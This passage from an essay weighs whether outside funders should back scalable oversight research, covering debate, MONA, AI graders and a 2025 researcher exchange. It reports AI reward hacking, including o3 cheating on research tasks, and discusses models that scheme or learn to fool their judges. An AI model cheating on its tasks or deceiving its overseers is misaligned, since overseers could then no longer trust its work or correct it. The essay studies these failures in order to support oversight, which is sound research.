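- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them
- multi-agent safety
- safety by design

Debate isn't among them. It shares a category with RLHF, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to put a lot of work into that category as a whole. They also warn that a funder would need to know how promising a line of research is, whether it could do harm, and which institutions are suited to it, none of which their study covers.

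### What companies have adopted since

The prediction has held up well for debate, which has no documented use in production at a frontier company. Companies have adopted AI graders and critics much faster, and some of these are closely related to oversight methods.

Moonshot AI's July 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model describes one such grader. On tasks such as creative writing, where a computer can't check the answer, the model compared its own answers against a set of rubrics, and the results served as a reward. Moonshot kept training the grader on tasks with checkable answers, hoping its judgment would also improve on tasks without them. People can judge most creative writing well enough, so this is preference tuning under the problem rule.

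DeepSeek went further with DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. It trained a verifier to read a mathematical proof, list the errors and give a score, and added a check on whether the listed errors were real. It then used the scores to reward a model that writes proofs. Human experts graded the early proofs, but in the last two rounds of training the system produced the grades itself. DeepSeek soon used the same reward method in a version of its general-purpose V3.2 model. This is AI-assisted critique of work that takes experts a long time to check, and DeepSeek paid for it because it made the model better at mathematics.

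OpenAI followed a similar path with code. Its CriticGPT research in 2024 was about helping labelers. In December 2025, its alignment researchers described an AI code reviewer that the company had built into its coding product, Codex. By 2026, OpenAI was also using a reasoning model to monitor its internal coding agents.

Companies have strong reasons to pay for oversight when a customer or a benchmark would expose the mistakes it catches, such as bugs or wrong proofs. The incentive is much weaker when a mistake fools the customer as well as the judge, as many of the wrong programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues would have done. The argument that oversight is neglected is therefore strongest for research on mistakes of that kind, which is only part of scalable oversight.

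### "Betting the farm" on scalable oversight

The 2023 edition of the Shallow Review seems to contradict the idea that companies neglect oversight. Its lead author, who signs as Gavin, wrote that the big labs seemed to be "betting the farm on scalable oversight". Yet the review also has one of the widest gaps in any of these sources. It puts about 1,000 FTEs in "prosaic alignment", which covers RLHF, DPO and similar methods, and about 30 in OpenAI's Superalignment team, a ratio of 33 to 1. Superalignment also worked on things other than oversight. The review doesn't estimate FTEs for the oversight groups it lists at DeepMind and Anthropic, so the ratio for the whole field would be lower.

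A company can bet heavily on oversight and still have few people working on it, because the size of the bet depends on how much the company would lose if oversight failed. Suppose a company has 1,000 people on tuning, 30 on oversight and 5 on every other way of supervising systems smarter than people. Its tuning-to-oversight ratio is 33, but 86% of the people preparing for those systems work on oversight. If oversight fails, the company has almost nothing else to fall back on. Read this way, the remark is a reason to worry more about a small oversight team.

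Money and computing power also gave a different picture from headcount. Gavin valued the computing power promised to Superalignment at roughly $100 million, or over $3 million per person. By that measure, OpenAI's commitment looked serious in 2023, but much less so after it dissolved the team in May 2024.

A company whose plans for superhuman AI depend on oversight has a reason to pay for the research eventually, but it may not start early enough. If it waits until people can no longer judge its models' work, it may then spend heavily on oversight and still be years behind. Outside money spent today would mainly make the research happen sooner, and a comparison of current spending doesn't measure that benefit.

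According to the review, more oversight research would reduce risk only if AI capabilities don't jump suddenly and models don't irreversibly learn the wrong lesson from training. Debate needs a judge who can still follow the argument, so a large enough jump in the debaters' abilities could make it fail however many people had worked on it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by Engels and colleagues models this problem with games in which oversight gets harder as the capability gap between the overseer and the overseen system grows.

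### The 2025 exchange over Open Philanthropy's research areas

When Open Philanthropy published its guide to research areas in 2025, commenters argued unusually directly about whether outside funders should support oversight. The argument was partly between people at AI companies. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and coauthor of MONA, started it, and Fabien Roger, who has worked at Redwood Research and Anthropic, took the other side. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood joined in. Much of the exchange, with the commenters' names, is on the Alignment Forum page *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*.

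Shah liked many of the topics but was sad to see so little on alignment, by which he meant building a system that does what its developer intended. Only one area, alternatives to adversarial training, seemed directly relevant to him. Most of the rest was evaluation, or basic science that might prove useful later. He wanted more work on scalable oversight that trains the systems, on MONA and other forms of mild optimization, and on combining several safety techniques in one working system. He was less excited about improved variants of RLHF and Constitutional AI, though he considered them directly relevant to alignment too.

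The absence was a change for Open Philanthropy. Its 2021 draft of an earlier call described "techniques for enhancing human feedback" in detail as one of several research directions.

Roger replied, with low confidence, that extra work on oversight and MONA was unlikely to help. He thought companies would find and use such a method without any push from safety researchers if it made models more capable. If it didn't, they wouldn't use it, because the case that it reduced risk would be too weak. His main example was debate, which he expected academics working on RLHF to adopt if it improved feedback.

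We can write his objection as a formula. Let $p_0$ be the probability that a company adopts a method without the outside research, $p_1$ the probability with it, and $B$ the reduction in risk from adopting it. The research is then worth

$$(p_1 - p_0)\,B.$$

Roger worries that both probabilities are close to 1 for methods that improve products and close to 0 for methods that don't, so the difference between them is small in either case. Shah's position depends on there being methods in between, which companies would probably adopt if someone else had done the hard part.

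Roger said a technique would persuade him that such methods exist if it didn't reduce performance but was so hard to get working that product teams wouldn't bother unless safety researchers had already done it. Demonstrations of when it is dangerous not to use debate or MONA would also persuade him, as would evidence that these methods speed up safety-critical work, such as conceptual alignment research, more than ordinary training does.

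Shah gave some credence to all three. For debate, he put the most weight on how hard it is to get working, which was why he weakly bet that those academics wouldn't adopt it. He admitted that debate didn't work yet, but thought it more likely than not that it would get decent results with language models in at least one domain, possibly a toy one, by the end of 2025. He thought the main bottleneck was that the models weren't capable enough. He compared debate with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which had the same problem until about 2024 and then took off.

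The argument over MONA was about its "alignment tax", the performance or money that a developer gives up by using a safer method. Shah agreed that nobody knew how large this tax would be. He saw no reason to accept it yet, because there was little serious reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developer wanted. Greenblatt doubted that MONA would ever perform well enough to justify its share of a safety budget. Roger thought that companies willing to accept an alignment tax should usually accept it for other measures, such as using weaker models where possible or adding AI control measures.

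Roger also thought the idea behind MONA was obvious. He expected that if companies ever had trouble with models that schemed over many steps, they would decide on their own to reward shorter-term behavior. Shah answered with an example in which ordinary training teaches a coding model to leave out error checks because this makes programs run faster. When the programs later fail, the company blames bad luck, fixes each failure as it comes up, and never suspects the training. A model trained with MONA might not learn the habit, and the company could measure that its code caused fewer bugs, even though nobody had identified the original problem.

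Roger called this "at least plausible", and more so once companies started to see such failures in their products. Shah added that a company trying MONA for the first time at that point would get bad results, so someone would need to practice in advance. The hard part is deciding what the overseer should approve of so that the model still performs well, and as far as Shah knew, nobody had tried to work that out.

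Roger and Shah had moved closer by the end. Roger edited his first comment to say that he had been "at least somewhat wrong". He had always been interested in debate as a defense against models that scheme, or against subtle reward hacking that doesn't show up in tests of feedback quality, and had thought the call covered both. When Shah asked where, Roger conceded that it covered only debate for AI control. They agreed that some worthwhile research on debate was missing. Shah also agreed that refining the training algorithms had little value, and wanted people to work on producing better data and approvals.

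Companies' work since then supports both Roger and Shah. DeepSeek's proof verifier is the kind of method Roger expected companies to develop on their own once it improved their models. But it took an elaborate procedure to get right, as Shah expected of debate, and it was built to find errors in proofs, not to catch a model that was hiding something. Reward hacking also became harder to dismiss within months, when METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks. METR could identify that cheating by examining the runs, so the figure doesn't measure how common invisible cheating is.

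### What the next dollar buys

People who treat a ratio as a measure of neglect usually assume that each doubling of a field adds the same amount of value. If the value of a field with $x$ researchers is $a \ln x$, the next researcher adds about $a/x$. With 500 people on tuning, 40 on oversight and the same $a$ for both, the next person on oversight adds about 12.5 times as much as the next person on tuning, which matches the ratio of tuning researchers to oversight researchers.

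The picture is wrong if a field can run out of useful things to do. Suppose that with today's models each field could remove at most 100 units of risk, and that $x$ researchers remove

$$V(x) = 100\left(1 - e^{-x/k}\right), \qquad V'(x) = \frac{100}{k}\,e^{-x/k}.$$

The derivative $V'(x)$ is approximately what one more researcher adds. The constant $k$ is the number of researchers it takes to get 63% of the possible benefit, so in a field with a small $k$, additional researchers soon add little. If $k$ is 250 for tuning, the 501st tuning researcher removes about 0.054 units. The table shows what the 41st oversight researcher would remove for different values of $k$.

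| $k$ for oversight | Risk removed by one more oversight researcher | Compared with one more tuning researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | One-eighth as much |
| 10 | 0.18 | 3.4 times as much |
| 20 | 0.68 | 12.5 times as much |
| 100 | 0.67 | 12.4 times as much |

In the top row, adding a researcher to oversight removes only an eighth as much risk as adding one to preference tuning, even though oversight is the smaller field and could remove just as much risk in total. All the numbers are invented, but the top row could be realistic for early 2025. If Shah was right that debate was mostly waiting for more capable models, a few teams may have been enough to run the experiments that were possible then, and another team would have added little. Better models would then make an additional researcher more valuable even if the headcount stayed the same. Models have improved a great deal since,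 so I expect the lower rows are closer to the truth now, but no headcount can confirm that.

The figures in the table also depend on each grant adding a researcher. If companies would have hired nine out of ten of the tuning researchers anyway, a grant for tuning is worth only a tenth as much, or 0.0054 units, and oversight is slightly better even in the top row. Roger's objection implies the same kind of discount for oversight. If half of that work would have happened anyway, its value falls to 0.0034 units and tuning is ahead again. Whether the work would have been funded anyway can therefore matter as much as the size of the field.

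Foundations usually choose between oversight and other safety research, not between oversight and tuning, so the gap with tuning is irrelevant to that choice. The AI Safety Research Tracker found far fewer conference papers on AI control than on scalable oversight, so the argument from neglect would favor funding control first.

An area can be neglected and still have few projects worth a large grant. Open Philanthropy's guide says the world has made only a small effort to align superintelligent systems, relative to the importance of the problem, and invites entirely new approaches, including ways to oversee models smarter than people. But the foundation set a high bar for these proposals, because earlier work had not made clear progress and it might not be able to tell which proposals were useful. It was prepared to start with planning grants of three or six months, which would pay people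 to write up an idea, consult advisors and look for cofounders.

### Oversight research outside the companies

Even if more oversight research is worthwhile, outside funders can support it only if people outside the companies can do it. Shah admitted that much of the work he wanted is better suited to companies, because it needs models near the frontier, a lot of computing power and the infrastructure to train language models by reinforcement learning, and because it yields fewer papers per dollar. But he argued that academia and nonprofits should try anyway, because they are so much larger than the frontier companies.

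Experiments on small models can also be misleading. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a finding from early work on RLHF that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some of their abilities when trained this way, while larger ones did not. A university lab that had tested only small models would have concluded that RLHF makes models less capable, which wasn't true of the larger ones. Small-model tests of debate or MONA could mislead in the same way. Results on small models can also be too favorable, as in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment with AI agents, whose success on small models didn't carry over to production.

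The obstacles are smaller than they were. Shah recalls that when the MONA project began, even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning was very hard to get working on language models at Google DeepMind, and he expected it to have become easier by 2025. Anyone can now download strong models such as Kimi K2, but K2 has a trillion parameters and few universities have the hardware to train it. Shah also said that the core MONA team had moved on to other work and that he would like others to continue the MONA research. This is better evidence of neglect than any ratio, because it identifies a specific piece of research that a company started and then left for someone else.

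Some oversight research needs little computing power. Proving that debate rewards honesty takes mathematicians. Finding out when people approve wrong answers takes reviewers, and Wen and colleagues needed only ten for their programming experiment. Researchers can also pay for access to a company's best model and test debate on it at inference, without training it. But Shah thinks training matters most, which leaves a gap in training research that grants alone can't close unless companies let outsiders train their models or funders pay for large amounts of computing.

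Outside researchers also need companies to use their results. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Shah said that company safety teams probably have the most influence on whether AI systems are technically safe. He works on one, so he isn't neutral, but nobody else can change how a frontier model is trained. A grant for oversight research is therefore worth more if a company team has said what result would make it adopt the method.

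Outsiders have a clearer advantage in showing that current training is causing harm, which was one of the things Roger said would change his mind. A company has little reason to disclose that its models have learned to fool their judges. Roger suggested that companies reveal enough about their training for outsiders to recognize such failures. Shah thought this would require drastically more openness, which would conflict with security and competition unless only a very small group saw the details.
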